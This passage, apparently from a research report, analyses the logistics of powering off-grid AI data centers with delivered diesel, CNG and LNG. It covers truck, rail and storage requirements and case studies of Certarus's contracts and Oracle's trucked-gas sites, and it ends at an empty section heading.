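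Kelly's objection about finding trucks is much weaker for an off-grid site, because its operator would know the demand months ahead and could contract for a few dozen dedicated trucks. The operator could also pump the fuel from a central set of tanks, whereas Kelly assumes that crews must distribute it among dozens or hundreds of small tanks under the generators. However, his point about terminals applies more strongly to an off-grid site, because the site would take a loading slot every 15 minutes, every day, at a terminal that can fill only a limited number of trucks an hour.

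### How CNG changes the operation

QUEST's *2012 Feasibility Study Compressed Natural Gas in NS Phase 1* (2012), a study for Nova Scotia customers beyond the gas grid, covers the equipment that customers need to reduce the gas's pressure. The gas cools sharply as it expands, so the site usually has to heat it too.

A driver can swap a full trailer for an empty one in perhaps half an hour, but the full one stays until the site has used its gas. A 500 MW site burns one trailer's gas every six minutes, faster than any single trailer can discharge, so it has to draw on many at once. If each trailer takes three hours to empty and waits an hour before or after, it stays for four hours. With ten arrivals an hour, about 40 trailers would be parked at the site at any moment, 30 of them discharging.

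This requires more trailers than tractors. With the same 90-mile haul and half an hour for the exchange at each end, a tractor's round trip takes five hours, so the site needs 50 tractors and about 170 drivers. A trailer spends four hours at the site, four on the road and some time at the hub. The operation needs 120 trailers if that cycle takes 12 hours and 240 if it takes a full day.

Trailers spend much of their time at the hub filling up. Clean Energy Fuels' *TrailerfillCNG Product Sheet* (2016) advertises filling rates of up to 5,000 cubic feet a minute. At that rate, a trailer holding 448,200 cubic feet would take 90 minutes to fill. The site burns 104 million cubic feet a day, or about 72,000 a minute, so the hub would have to fill about 15 trailers at a time, day and night, at the advertised maximum rate. The largest systems Clean Energy Fuels had installed by 2016 could handle about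 8,700 cubic feet a minute, so the site would need eight or nine of them.

Trailers might be harder to obtain than tractors or drivers. Hexagon Agility says it has supplied more than 2,200 TITAN modules worldwide, so a fleet of 240 would equal about a tenth of that total. In an undated presentation from the same manufacturer, *Bulk Hauling Equipment for CHG*, Baldwin gives a price of about $510,000 for an older, smaller module. At that price, 240 modules would cost more than $120 million.

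Data center developers are already spending sums of that size. Nebraska Public Media's *Lincoln company helping to power data centers* (2026) reports that Hexagon Agility received its largest order ever, $100 million for modules to supply several large data centers until pipelines reach them. At Baldwin's price, that would buy about 200 modules. Current prices are probably higher and the modules larger, so the order may include far fewer. Even 200 modules would be roughly enough for only one 500 MW site.

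### Night closures, slow roads and storms

A local road restriction, a terminal's opening hours or complaints from neighbours might limit deliveries to 12 hours a day. The same 98 diesel tankers would then arrive every seven minutes, instead of every 15 minutes around the clock. About eight would be on site at a time, and the operator would need ten unloading bays instead of six to keep the average wait under two minutes.

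Limiting deliveries to 12 hours a day would roughly double the number of trucks, from 25 to 49, because each would have time for only two trips a day instead of four. The number of drivers would hardly change, since each would still make two trips per shift. With CNG, a trailer would arrive every three minutes, and a truck would enter or leave through the gate every 90 seconds.

Bad weather can cause a shortage even if the road stays open. If snow slowed the trucks from 45 to 30 miles an hour, the round trip would take eight hours instead of six. The same 25 trucks could then make only 75 deliveries a day, 23 fewer than the site needs. To keep up, the operator would need eight more trucks when other customers might also want them.

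When a road closes completely, the site burns stored fuel and must replace it afterwards on top of its usual deliveries. A two-day closure means 196 missed loads. Making them up over the following week would take 126 tanker loads a day, one every 11 minutes, and 32 trucks instead of 25. Catching up in two days would take twice the usual fleet. Kelly cites Winter Storm Uri, when hospitals, utilities and data centers competed for scarce diesel, as evidence that the extra trucks may be unavailable when needed. A larger on-site fuel reserve would let the operator spread the recovery over more days and manage with fewer spare trucks.

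### Diesel by rail

A rail tank car holds about 29,000 gallons of diesel, the same as three and a half tank trucks. A 500 MW site would need 27 cars a day, and a 50 MW site would need fewer than three.

Railways can add a few tank cars at a time to mixed-freight trains, and a local locomotive then moves them to the customer. This would suit a 50 MW site, which could take about 19 cars a week in one or two visits. A 500 MW site would more likely use unit trains, which carry a single commodity from one origin to one destination. A unit train of 100 tank cars would bring 2.9 million gallons, enough for 3.7 days at 500 MW or 37 days at 50 MW. The larger site would receive one train roughly every four days instead of 98 trucks every day.

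The site would have to receive a whole trainload of fuel at each arrival. A tank car is about 60 feet long, so 100 of them stretch for more than a mile. The operator would need either a siding (a track beside the main line) long enough to hold the whole train, or several shorter parallel tracks and a locomotive to move the cars between them. Workers would connect the cars to an unloading rack, a row of hoses and pumps along the track. If each car takes four hours to connect, drain and disconnect, a rack with 17 positions could empty the train in 24 hours. Together, the pumps would have to move about 2,000 gallons a minute, and the tanks would need room for the fuel that the generators had not yet burned.

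An operator could use a smaller rack by unloading more slowly. Five positions in constant use would keep up with 27 cars a day, but the train would then stand at the site for more than three days while the operator paid for idle cars.

The formula for trucks also gives the number of rail cars needed, but rail journeys take longer. If a car needs eight days to load, travel, unload and return, the site needs about 217 cars, or a little over two full trains. Delays are also more serious than with trucks, because a late train holds up almost four days' worth of fuel, compared with a fraction of an hour's worth for a late tanker.

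Rail is less flexible than trucking because the last few miles to the site are often a branch line with no alternative route. Truck drivers can take another road around an accident or a flood, and the operator can send trucks to a different terminal the next day. If the site has no track, the operator must build a spur from the nearest railway, which requires land and the railway's agreement.

The alternative is transloading, in which workers pump the fuel from rail cars into trucks at a siding some distance away, and the trucks drive the last miles. If the drive is 10 miles at 30 miles an hour, and loading and unloading take an hour each, a round trip takes two hours and 40 minutes. Eleven trucks could then do the work of 25 on the 90-mile route, with about half as many drivers. The site would still receive 98 tankers a day, because the fuel would still arrive by truck.

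### Why LNG in tank cars is not an option for now

Trains could also deliver LNG in principle. A 500 MW site would need 43 tank cars a day, each holding about 30,000 gallons. The Congressional Research Service's *Rail Transportation of Liquefied Natural Gas* describes possible shipments ranging from a few cars in a mixed train to unit trains of 100 cars. A 100-car train would supply the site for a little over two days.

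American law does not generally allow LNG to travel in rail tank cars. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal agency that regulates dangerous cargo, restored the older rules in June 2025 through *Hazardous Materials* (2025). LNG may travel by rail in UN T75 portable tanks, but a company that wants to use tank cars must apply for a special permit, which PHMSA considers case by case.

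The restoration ended an attempt to open the railways to LNG. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation in April 2019 to propose a rule within 100 days and finish it within 13 months. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2019) proposed to allow LNG in an existing type of tank car for very cold liquids. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, called the proposal "detrimental to public safety", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Liquid Natural Gas by Rail Rule* (2025). The final rule of July 2020 required a new version of the car with a thicker, stronger outer tank.

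Luczak's *LNG By Rail Rule Vacated* reports that environmental groups, 14 states and the Puyallup Tribe of Indians sued over the LNG-by-rail rule. Under President Biden, PHMSA suspended the rule in September 2023 until it completed a new one or until June 30, 2025, whichever came first. The court struck the rule down in January 2025, finding that PHMSA should have prepared an environmental impact statement. The ruling was about procedure, so it does not prevent PHMSA from trying again with a proper study.

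PHMSA may reopen the railways to LNG tank cars. The same month it restored the old rules, it asked companies whether they wanted to ship LNG and similar liquids in tank cars, with comments due in August 2025. A more recent PHMSA proposal, described in the National Law Review's *PHMSA Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to Safety Regulations for LNG Facilities* (2026), covers LNG plants and storage sites and would not allow LNG in rail tank cars.

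Special permits for LNG by rail have a poor record. In December 2019, PHMSA gave Energy Transport Solutions a permit to move LNG 200 miles in tank cars from a planned plant in Wyalusing, Pennsylvania, to a planned export terminal in Gibbstown, New Jersey. Local and national groups campaigned against the project, and the government refused to renew the permit in 2023. One of the opponents announced the refusal in the Sierra Club's *Gibbstown/Wyalusing LNG by Rail permit renewal DENIED by Federal Government* (2023).

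Even with a new rule, LNG deliveries by rail would not start quickly. Nexus Media News' *LNG By Rail Regs Shelved* reported in 2023, citing the Associated Press, that nobody had ordered any of the special LNG cars, that each would take 18 months to build, and that a viable service would need hundreds. PHMSA confirmed in 2025 that no operator had been moving LNG by tank car under the 2020 rule, but it knew of at least one manufacturer that had built cars to the new design for other very cold liquids, so the industry has some experience building them. With an eight-day cycle, a 500 MW site would need about 340 cars.

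### LNG in tank containers

A tank container is an insulated tank inside a frame with the dimensions of a shipping container, so cranes can move it between ships, trains and trucks. The UN T75 tanks that PHMSA still permits on railways are tank containers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government approved the first American rail shipments of LNG in these containers in 2015, between Anchorage and Fairbanks in Alaska, and a second route in 2017, between Jacksonville and Miami in Florida. Japanese companies have moved LNG by rail in tank containers since the early 2000s.

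These cases show that the method works, but both American routes needed individual approval. According to the Harvard programme, shipments before 2020 needed either a special permit from PHMSA or a portable tank with approval from the Federal Railroad Administration, the railway safety regulator. The restored rules bring back those requirements.

A 40-foot tank container holds roughly as much LNG as a road trailer, so a 500 MW site would need about 129 containers a day. If each flat rail car carried two, the site would need 65 cars a day, more than twice as many as it would for diesel. A 100-car train would bring enough fuel for about a day and a half. A 50 MW site would need 13 containers a day, or seven flat cars, which a railway could add to an ordinary freight train.

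At a siding away from the site, a crane could lift each container from the train onto a truck, so nobody would have to pump LNG between vehicles. The site could then draw fuel from the container while it was parked on site, much as it would from a CNG trailer. At 500 MW, however, the crane would have to lift a full container off the train and put an empty one back every 11 minutes. All 129 loads would still arrive at the gate by truck, as with transloaded diesel.

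CNG is an even less likely rail cargo. Hexagon Agility lists only trucks and ships as allowed transport for its TITAN modules. A 500 MW site without its own rail connection would therefore receive about 100 trucks a day if it burned diesel, and more if it burned either form of gas.

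## How much fuel must be kept on site?

The operator of a 500 MW diesel site keeps days of storage, meaning enough fuel to carry the full load for that long without deliveries, in case a storm or an accident closes the road. With a tanker arriving every 15 minutes, the site could in principle run on a few hours' worth of fuel, but it would lose power the first time the road closed for longer than that.

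### What sets the days of storage

A site must store at least enough fuel to last between normal deliveries. Trucks arrive so often that this minimum is close to zero, but a 500 MW site that receives a unit train every 3.7 days must store nearly four days of fuel.

Less frequent deliveries require more storage. GIIGNL's *Gibraltar opens LNG regasification terminal* (2019) describes an 80 MW gas-fired power plant with five LNG tanks of 1,000 cubic metres each and deliveries by ship twice a month. In the base case, the full tanks would last 6.4 days at full output. If a ship comes every 15 days, the plant can average only about 34 MW, which may be enough for a town whose demand rises and falls. A data center with a constant 80 MW load would need more than twice as many tanks on the same schedule.

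Sites need a reserve above that minimum for bad weather. The *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) from ISO New England, the region's grid operator, describes a 19-day cold spell. Many power plants switched from gas to oil, and heavy snow then disrupted oil deliveries along the East Coast while the plants competed for fuel. According to ISO New England's *21-Day Energy Assessment* (2026), the region's plants burned 5.6 million gallons of distillate, the class of fuel that includes diesel, between January 28 and 29, which is as much as a 500 MW site would burn in a week.

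Snow is more likely to slow deliveries than to stop them for weeks, and the stock then lasts longer than its nominal days:

Days until empty = days of storage ÷ share of deliveries missing

If slow roads cut a 500 MW site's deliveries from 98 to 75 a day, a one-day fuel reserve would cover the shortfall for about four days and a seven-day reserve would cover it for 30. If deliveries fell by half, a seven-day reserve would last two weeks, so the site would run out before a 19-day cold spell ended.

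A supplier can also fail when the roads are clear, for example if a liquefaction plant breaks down. The gas utility in Fairbanks, Alaska, which depends on LNG from elsewhere in the state, had to hold at least five days of LNG for customers whose supply it could not interrupt (Nelson, 2019, *RCA OKs LNG storage service for Fairbanks utilities FNG, IGU*). Storage offers less protection against high prices. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that conflict in the Middle East raised US diesel prices by up to 40 percent. If such a rise lasted for months, a week's stock would run out long before prices fell.

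The amount of fuel worth storing also depends on the cost of an interruption, most of which comes from idle chips. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a power failure destroys only the work since the last save. If an hour on an H100 is worth $2, the 385,000 H100s at a 500 MW site lose about $18 million for each idle day. A week's diesel would cost about $22 million at an assumed $4 a gallon, and the operator could eventually burn it. Preventing a single day's stoppage would therefore recover most of the cost of a week's stock.

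Some operators, such as developers training their own models, could keep less fuel on site. Data centers that sell computing typically owe customers large deductions when service fails, according to Legal 500's *Reliable Power* (2026). A developer training its own models has no such customers and could switch off half its chips to make the remaining fuel last twice as long.

### One, three and seven days of fuel

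| Fuel and load | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel, 50 MW | 78,600 gallons | 236,000 gallons | 550,000 gallons |
| Diesel, 500 MW | 786,000 gallons | 2.4 million gallons | 5.5 million gallons (131,000 barrels) |
| LNG, 50 MW | 129,000 gallons | 386,000 gallons | 900,000 gallons |
| LNG, 500 MW | 1.3 million gallons | 3.9 million gallons | 9 million gallons |
| CNG, 50 MW | 24 trailers | 72 trailers | 168 trailers |
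| CNG, 500 MW | 240 trailers | 720 trailers | 1,680 trailers |

The trailer counts are based on 450 MMBtu of usable gas per trailer. A seven-day supply of CNG at 500 MW is 730 million cubic feet, measured at atmospheric pressure.

### Diesel in steel tanks

A factory-built tank small enough to travel by road might hold 30,000 gallons, so storing seven days of fuel at 500 MW would take more than 180 tanks. The operator would more likely use field-erected tanks, which crews weld together on site from steel plates. A tank 100 feet across and 40 feet high has a usable capacity of about 2.1 million gallons, allowing for empty space at the top and fuel below the outlet. Three would hold more than the week's supply. A site supplied by unit train would need a fourth to have room for a whole trainload before its reserve ran down.

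If the largest tank leaks, the containment wall around the tanks has to hold its contents plus rainwater. With 50 feet between the tanks and around them, the enclosure would cover 2.3 acres. Fuel from one full tank would stand a little under four feet deep inside the enclosure, so a five-foot wall would be enough. Unloading bays, pumps and space for waiting trucks might bring the total to about five acres.

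The pumps would have to send about 550 gallons a minute through pipes to the engines, usually by way of small tanks beside them. Without the pipes, trucks would have to fill each generator's own tank. Data Center Frontier's *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier*, a sponsored article, describes a hypothetical campus where 60 generators burn 7,000 gallons an hour in total and each pump truck can unload only 2,000 gallons an hour. At that unloading rate, a 500 MW site would need 17 trucks pumping at once, around the clock.

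Diesel also picks up water and sediment, and microbes can grow in it. Operators clean it by circulating it through filters and water separators, a process called fuel polishing. Polishing matters most for backup fuel that sits for months. An off-grid site would replace its stock every week but would still have to filter the fuel before it reached the engines.

### LNG in insulated tanks

Small LNG sites use factory-built tanks insulated like the road trailers, often horizontal ones called bullets. PHMSA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2021) lists 50,000- and 75,000-gallon tanks at a Fairbanks storage site. To hold seven days of fuel, a 500 MW site would need at least 120 of the 75,000-gallon tanks, or 34 tanks of the size used in Gibraltar. For a 50 MW site, 12 of the 75,000-gallon tanks would be enough.

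For larger volumes, builders use a flat-bottomed tank that keeps the LNG near atmospheric pressure. Fairbanks has one that holds 5.25 million gallons, with an outer wall about 115 feet across and a domed roof 110 feet above its foundation. When it was nearly finished, the utility's general manager told KUAC, a local broadcaster, that it could supply existing customers for about 80 days. A 500 MW data center would empty the tank in four days, so it would need two such tanks for a week's supply. The State of Connecticut's *What is LNG?* describes utility tanks of 14.6 million gallons, each of which would supply the data center for 11 days.

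Large tanks take time to build. The Fairbanks utility awarded its contract in December 2017, and the builder finished the tank in the last quarter of 2019. An operator who chose trucked fuel to start quickly would probably begin with bullet tanks, or with parked LNG trailers connected to mobile vaporizers. Connecticut's gas companies use such trailers and vaporizers during pipeline maintenance.

The Fairbanks tank has a full-containment design, in which the concrete outer wall can hold all the LNG if the inner steel tank fails. The utility had first planned a single-containment tank, whose outer wall would crack if the cold liquid touched it, so it needed a separate dike. Full containment uses more concrete but takes up less land.

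Pumps move the LNG from the tank to vaporizers, which warm it with outside air or a heated fluid. Each pump in the Fairbanks tank delivers 400 gallons a minute, and a 500 MW site would need more than twice that flow. The site could easily supply the heat, because vaporizing the LNG takes less than 2 percent of the energy that the fuel later releases. Natural Gas World's *LNG comes to Gibraltar* describes a design that uses waste heat from the power station.

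Boil-off gas is a small problem while the generators are running, because they can burn it. In large tanks, typically on the order of 0.1 percent of the LNG boils off each day. At that rate, a site storing 9 million gallons would have 9,000 gallons boil off each day, compared with the 1.3 million it burned. Compressors at Fairbanks remove this gas from the tank. If the generators stopped for long, the operator would have to liquefy the gas again, flare it or vent it.

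Safety distances can take up more land than the equipment. Spilled LNG forms a cold, flammable cloud that drifts along the ground before it warms and rises. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flammable vapor-gas dispersion protection* (2013) requires an exclusion zone, calculated for local conditions, around each LNG container and transfer system. These rules cover gas utilities like the one in Fairbanks and may not apply to a data center's own tanks, but the hazard is the same. The Fairbanks engineers planned for a 6,000-gallon leak, the amount one pump could spill in ten minutes, and built a basin to catch it.

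The Fairbanks utility had a permit to fill 7.66 acres of wetland beside its existing plant for the expansion. A plant with two such tanks, vaporizers and unloading bays might cover 12 acres. If the operator also had to control the land within 500 feet, the total would exceed 60 acres, although some of that could hold roads or parking.

### CNG on parked trailers

The CNG trailers are parked in rows, and hoses connect some of them to pressure-reduction skids, which are steel frames holding the valves and heaters. Certarus, a CNG supplier, lists portable compressors, mobile storage units and gas delivery systems among the equipment for a 50 MW data center.

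CNG trailers cost too much to serve as a large reserve. At Baldwin's price per module, storage for a week's fuel at 500 MW would cost more than $850 million. A CNG site would therefore probably hold no more than a day's fuel, or keep backup diesel or LNG for generators that could burn it.

*Certarus lands 135MW onsite gas supply deal for US data center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Certarus plans to use about 200 trailers to fuel 135 MW of generation. In the base case, the site would burn 65 trailers' worth of gas a day, so 200 full trailers would hold about three days' fuel. The site would have less than that on hand because many trailers would be on the road or filling at the hub, and less still if the trailers were smaller. At the same ratio of trailers to load, a 500 MW site would need about 740 trailers, three times the 240 needed for a one-day delivery cycle with no reserve.

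Allowing 2,000 square feet per trailer for parking and turning, 240 full trailers and 40 more in use would occupy about 13 acres.

| 500 MW layout | Storage | Main equipment | Rough land area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | Seven days | 3 field-erected tanks | 5 acres |
| LNG | Seven days | 2 flat-bottomed tanks of the Fairbanks size | 12 acres, plus safety distances |
| CNG | One day | 280 trailer spaces | 13 acres |
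| CNG | Seven days | 1,720 trailer spaces | 79 acres |

The areas exclude the generators and are only good enough to compare the fuels.

### When diesel storage stops looking like backup

Ordinary data centers usually keep 48 hours' worth of diesel, or about 1.75 million gallons for a 500 MW site, according to Kelly. Latitude Media gives a maximum of 96 hours. Operators have no agreed standard. e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* quotes a BloombergNEF analyst as saying that some operators in Texas are considering 50 to 100 hours.

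A 50 MW off-grid site with seven days of storage would hold 550,000 gallons, as much as a conventional 175 MW data center with 48 hours of backup. Its tanks would look large only to someone who knew how small the load was. At 500 MW, seven days of storage would be 5.5 million gallons, as much as an 875 MW campus with 96 hours of backup. Few data centers are that big, so the volume would be harder to explain as backup. Storing enough diesel for more than about four days at full load exceeds normal backup practice at any size, but an off-grid site with only two or three days of storage would not stand out by volume.

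The difference is clearer in how often the operator refills the tanks. At the typical standby use that Caterpillar describes, a data center with 48 hours of storage would burn about three tankfuls a year. An off-grid site with seven days of storage would burn 52 tankfuls.

Short periods of heavy fuel use are normal. Testing a new 100 MW site can consume hundreds of thousands of gallons in a few days, according to the tank supplier Western Global, because the operator may run every generator at full output for 24 to 48 hours. Emergencies can also extend the use of backup generators. During heat waves in summer 2026, the US Department of Energy allowed the use of data centers' backup generators across a grid region covering 13 states, according to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*.

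Norway's emission rules offer a possible dividing line between backup and regular generation. Legal 500 reports that emergency generators there are exempt from standard emission limits only if the facility runs them for no more than 500 hours a year, averaged over three years. An off-grid site would pass 500 hours in 21 days. A few days of heavy refuelling could therefore reflect a test or a power cut, but several weeks of it would be hard to explain as backup use unless the region had a prolonged emergency.

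LNG storage is less common at data centers, though Robb reports that some of Sapphire's data center customers use it only for backup.

### More storage does not mean fewer deliveries

Extra storage lets the operator choose when fuel arrives, but the site still burns 98 tanker loads a day at 500 MW. For example, a site that stored enough fuel for a weekend could stop deliveries on Saturday and Sunday, but it would need 137 loads each weekday. Filling seven days of storage would take another 688 loads before normal operation began.

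For a 500 MW site, each added day of storage requires 786,000 gallons of tank space, more than a third of a large tank. To run for 90 days without deliveries, the site would need 71 million gallons in 34 such tanks, on roughly 20 acres. Filling them would take more than 8,800 tanker loads.

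## What happened where data centers and power plants ran on delivered fuel?

Several large American data centers have used CNG or plan to, despite the number of trailers it requires, because a supplier can start trucking gas long before a pipeline company finishes a line. Certarus, a subsidiary of the Canadian fuel distributor Superior Plus, announced three contracts to supply data centers with CNG between September 2025 and May 2026. On October 8, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle, which rents out computing power from its data centers, had relied on trucked gas in Utah and Texas.

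These cases allow only a partial check of the delivery arithmetic, because the companies have published the power they expect to supply and, in one case, the number of trailers, but no daily count of deliveries. Power plants and mines that ran on delivered diesel have longer histories, and some have better delivery counts.

### Certarus's three contracts

Certarus announced the first contract on September 3, 2025. It would supply gas for about 50 MW of on-site generation to a "major hyperscale data center operator" (a company that runs very large computing sites) in the United States. Certarus did not name the customer or the state. It was already moving equipment to the site, and it promised gas around the clock from the first generator tests until a permanent pipeline took over.

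The site probably received fewer trailers at first than full load would require, since operators usually test generators and servers in stages.

The second contract, announced on April 20, 2026, is much larger. According to Superior Plus' *Superior Announces Significant Data Center Growth at Certarus*, its subsidiary Certarus will supply gas for about 135 MW of prime power, meaning continuous rather than backup generation. Deliveries should begin in mid-2027 under a two-and-a-half-year agreement. Certarus expects to use about 200 trailers and to earn more than $300 million, or roughly $11 per MMBtu if the generators run at full load throughout. Superior Plus did not identify the data center's owner or location, or Certarus' partner, which it described as a "global leader in power generation solutions".

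Of the three, the 135 MW contract is the closest to supplying a site that never gets a pipeline. Certarus presented its 50 MW supply as a bridge to a pipeline, but Superior Plus mentioned no pipeline that would replace the trailers at the 135 MW site. At full load for the whole contract term, that site would need about 59,000 trailer loads.

The third contract is the only one with a published location. On May 13, 2026, Certarus announced a loading hub southeast of Salt Lake City, Utah, and a contract to be the main gas supplier of a 60 MW data center in the area. Both were due to start that month. The trucks would serve the data center through testing and early operation, until permanent infrastructure was ready. Certarus again did not name the customer.

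| Contract | Announced | Expected start | Loads a day at full load | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW, location unnamed | September 2025 | Deployment under way | 24 | 60 minutes |
| 135 MW, location unnamed | April 2026 | Mid-2027 | 65 | 22 minutes |
| 60 MW, near Salt Lake City | May 2026 | May 2026 | 29 | 50 minutes |

The last two columns are base-case estimates with 450 MMBtu of usable gas per trailer.

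### Why 135 MW might need 200 trailers

If Certarus shares the 65 daily loads equally among 200 trailers, each will make one delivery about every three days.

A three-day cycle is slow for a 90-mile haul. A trailer could fill up, travel to the site, empty and return in 12 to 24 hours, so 32 to 65 trailers would be enough to keep the generators running. Certarus may have several reasons for planning to use three to six times as many.

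The data center's operator may want a fuel reserve in case snow or a breakdown at the hub interrupts deliveries. If 65 trailers were in circulation, the other 135 could stand full at the site. Those 135 would hold about two days' fuel, a modest reserve for a data center with no pipeline, and would take up around six acres.

The haul may also be long. A trailer that travels 400 miles each way at 45 miles an hour spends almost 18 hours on the road, not counting rest stops, and more time waiting at both ends. Certarus would also need spare trailers to cover inspection and repair. The announcement does not give the distance to the hub, so it is impossible to tell from the number of trailers how much of the cycle is travel and how much is storage.

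The type of generator and the size of the trailers matter too.

| Generator and trailer | Loads a day at 135 MW | Average cycle with 200 trailers |
|---|---|---|
| Engines at the base-case heat rate, 450 MMBtu | 65 | 3.1 days |
| Simple-cycle turbines at 11,000 Btu per kWh, 450 MMBtu | 79 | 2.5 days |
| Bloom Energy fuel cells, 450 MMBtu | 42 to 51 | 3.9 to 4.8 days |
| Engines at the base-case heat rate, 200 MMBtu (steel cylinders) | 146 | 1.4 days |

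The fleet would have much less spare capacity if its trailers were steel, but that is unlikely because Superior Plus describes the Certarus fleet as high-capacity. With large trailers, each trailer would have more than two days to complete a cycle for every type of generator in the table. Certarus therefore seems to have planned for a long haul, a sizeable reserve, or both.

The fleet's size is consistent with the base case but doesn't confirm it. Two hundred trailers could make from 40 to more than 200 deliveries a day, depending on how often each one travels. Records of gate arrivals over a few ordinary weeks would be a much better test.

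### Oracle near Salt Lake City and in West Texas

*Oracle moves gas by trucks to keep its AI data centres* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's October 8 report on trucked gas at Oracle sites. Oracle had used road deliveries from Certarus at a site outside Salt Lake City for more than a year while it waited for a pipeline. In Shackelford County, Texas, trucked gas was powering early work at a campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The supplier there was VoltaGrid, which installs and runs gas generators for customers.

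The accounts of Bloomberg's reporting differ on how the Utah site used the gas. Stan writes that deliveries kept the site "running", which suggests working computers. In *为交付算力，甲骨文用卡车运天然气为数据中心供电*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 鲍 writes that the deliveries kept the project moving forward, which could mean construction and testing for much of the period. Neither account gives the site's load, so they do not establish that trucks supplied tens of megawatts continuously for a year.

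It is unclear which of Certarus's announced contracts, if either, covered the Utah site. Deliveries that had lasted more than a year by October 2026 must have begun before October 2025. Certarus expected to start supplying its 60 MW customer in May 2026, so that contract alone cannot cover the whole period. The 50 MW contract fits the dates, but Certarus gave no location for it. Oracle could be the customer in both contracts, in one or in neither, and Certarus may have supplied Oracle under an agreement it never announced.

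Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the projects. The Texas claim came from only one of them, according to ServerNews' Russian summary, *Oracle наладила «виртуальные газопроводы» для своих ИИ ЦОД*. Oracle did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment, but Stan reports that it posted about a gas supplier on social media shortly after receiving the request. 鲍 quotes the post, in which Oracle thanked VoltaGrid for a cost-effective power solution that let customers use Oracle's computing capacity on time. Oracle's relationship with VoltaGrid had been public for a year, so the post adds little evidence that the gas came by truck, but it does not deny it.

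Trucks could deliver only a small part of the fuel the finished Texas campus would need. Its 1,400 MW of computing equipment would need about 670 trailers of fuel a day in the base case, or about one every two minutes, not counting cooling. A few dozen loads a day could run construction equipment, test the first engines and start an early group of servers, which fits Bloomberg's reported phrase, "early work".

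### The plan for Project Jupiter

Oracle is considering truck deliveries for a third site, Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico. Developers plan to power it with up to 2,450 MW of Bloom Energy fuel cells, and it too would serve OpenAI. The gas should come through the Green Chile pipeline, a line of about 27 kilometres from an existing interstate system, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные*.

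The pipeline is late because New Mexico twice refused to let its builder cross state land, the second time on July 14, 2026. ServerNews, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the builder's attempts to find another way also failed. The regulator objected to a simplified federal approval, the project did not qualify for an exemption from federal review, and a private landowner would not agree to a route around the state land. Trucked gas was the remaining fallback.

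In August the builder delayed the expected start of service from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027 (The Next Web, 2026). Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think even that date is optimistic and expect the first gas in April or May. To run 100 MW from February 1 until a pipeline opened on May 1, Oracle would need about 3,200 trailer loads, based on SemiAnalysis's latest estimate of trailer capacity.

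Gas deliveries alone would not let the site start, because the fuel cells also need an air permit. Holbrook and colleagues report that the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceedings on August 23, 2026. On September 1, the court refused to lift the halt even temporarily.

Trucks could not run the whole campus either. At SemiAnalysis's rate, 2,450 MW would take more than 880 loads a day, or one every 98 seconds. ServerNews reports that an earlier SemiAnalysis analysis put the practical limit for trucked supply at 100 to 200 MW. The largest American project SemiAnalysis knew of was 135 MW, the same size as Certarus's contract of April 2026. The limit is a judgement about what suppliers can manage today, and a customer that bought its own trailers and built its own hub might exceed it. Still, no publicly known data center has come near 500 MW on trucked gas.

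### How long one trailer lasts at 100 MW

Ellie Holbrook of SemiAnalysis told Bloomberg that a large trailer would power 100 MW of Project Jupiter for about 40 minutes, according to 聯合新聞網's *甲骨文靠卡車送氣為AI資料中心供電 大摩警告工程延後恐添債務壓力*, a Taiwanese account of the report. Two short calculations turn her estimate into a delivery rate:

Electricity per trailer = 100 MW × 40/60 hours = 67 MWh

Loads per day = 24 × 60 ÷ 40 = 36

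In the base case, a 100 MW site would need 48 trailer loads of gas a day, a third more than Holbrook's estimate. Each trailer holds 450 MMBtu of usable gas, which produces 50 MWh at 9,000 Btu per kWh, enough to run the site for 30 minutes.

The difference probably comes mostly from the generators. The base case assumes engines, while Project Jupiter would use Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which need 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kWh. At those heat rates, a 450 MMBtu trailer lasts 38 to 46 minutes, so the site needs 31 to 38 loads a day. Holbrook's 40 minutes corresponds to 6,750 Btu per kWh with the same trailer, which is within the fuel cells' range.

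Larger trailers could explain only part of the gap. A trailer would have to deliver 600 MMBtu to run 100 MW of engines for 40 minutes at the base-case heat rate. Hexagon Agility's largest module holds only about 526 MMBtu when full, and some of that stays in the cylinders. Holbrook must have assumed either a bigger trailer or something more efficient than the base-case engines.

The planned pipeline's capacity, up to 400 million cubic feet a day according to The Next Web, supports the fuel-cell explanation. If 2,450 MW of fuel cells used all of that gas, their heat rate would be about 7,050 Btu per kWh, close to the upper end of Bloom Energy's range. Pipeline companies often build in spare capacity, so the fuel cells may use less gas per kWh than that.

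Three months earlier, in July 2026, SemiAnalysis had published a higher estimate of about 55 loads a day for 100 MW, or one every 26 minutes, according to ServerNews. ServerNews calls the fuel liquefied gas, but that is too many loads for LNG. A full-size LNG trailer carries 840 MMBtu, so even engines would need only 26 loads a day. If the fuel were CNG, 55 loads a day would mean about 390 MMBtu per trailer with engines, which is plausible for a slightly smaller trailer or one that returns with more gas left in it. With fuel cells at 6,750 Btu per kWh, it would mean about 295 MMBtu per trailer.

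| Estimate for 100 MW on CNG | Minutes per trailer | MWh per trailer | Loads a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook, October 2026 | 40 | 67 | 36 |
| 450 MMBtu, Bloom Energy's best heat rate | 46 | 77 | 31 |
| 450 MMBtu, Bloom Energy's worst heat rate | 38 | 63 | 38 |
| 450 MMBtu, base case | 30 | 50 | 48 |
| SemiAnalysis, July 2026, as reported by ServerNews | 26 | 44 | 55 |

A count of 48 trailers a day could therefore mean a load anywhere from about 87 MW, at the July rate, to about 155 MW, with the best fuel cells. An observer would need to know the trailer model and the type of generator to narrow that range. The count alone would still distinguish a site of this size from a factory that takes a few trailers a day.

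### When each fact became public

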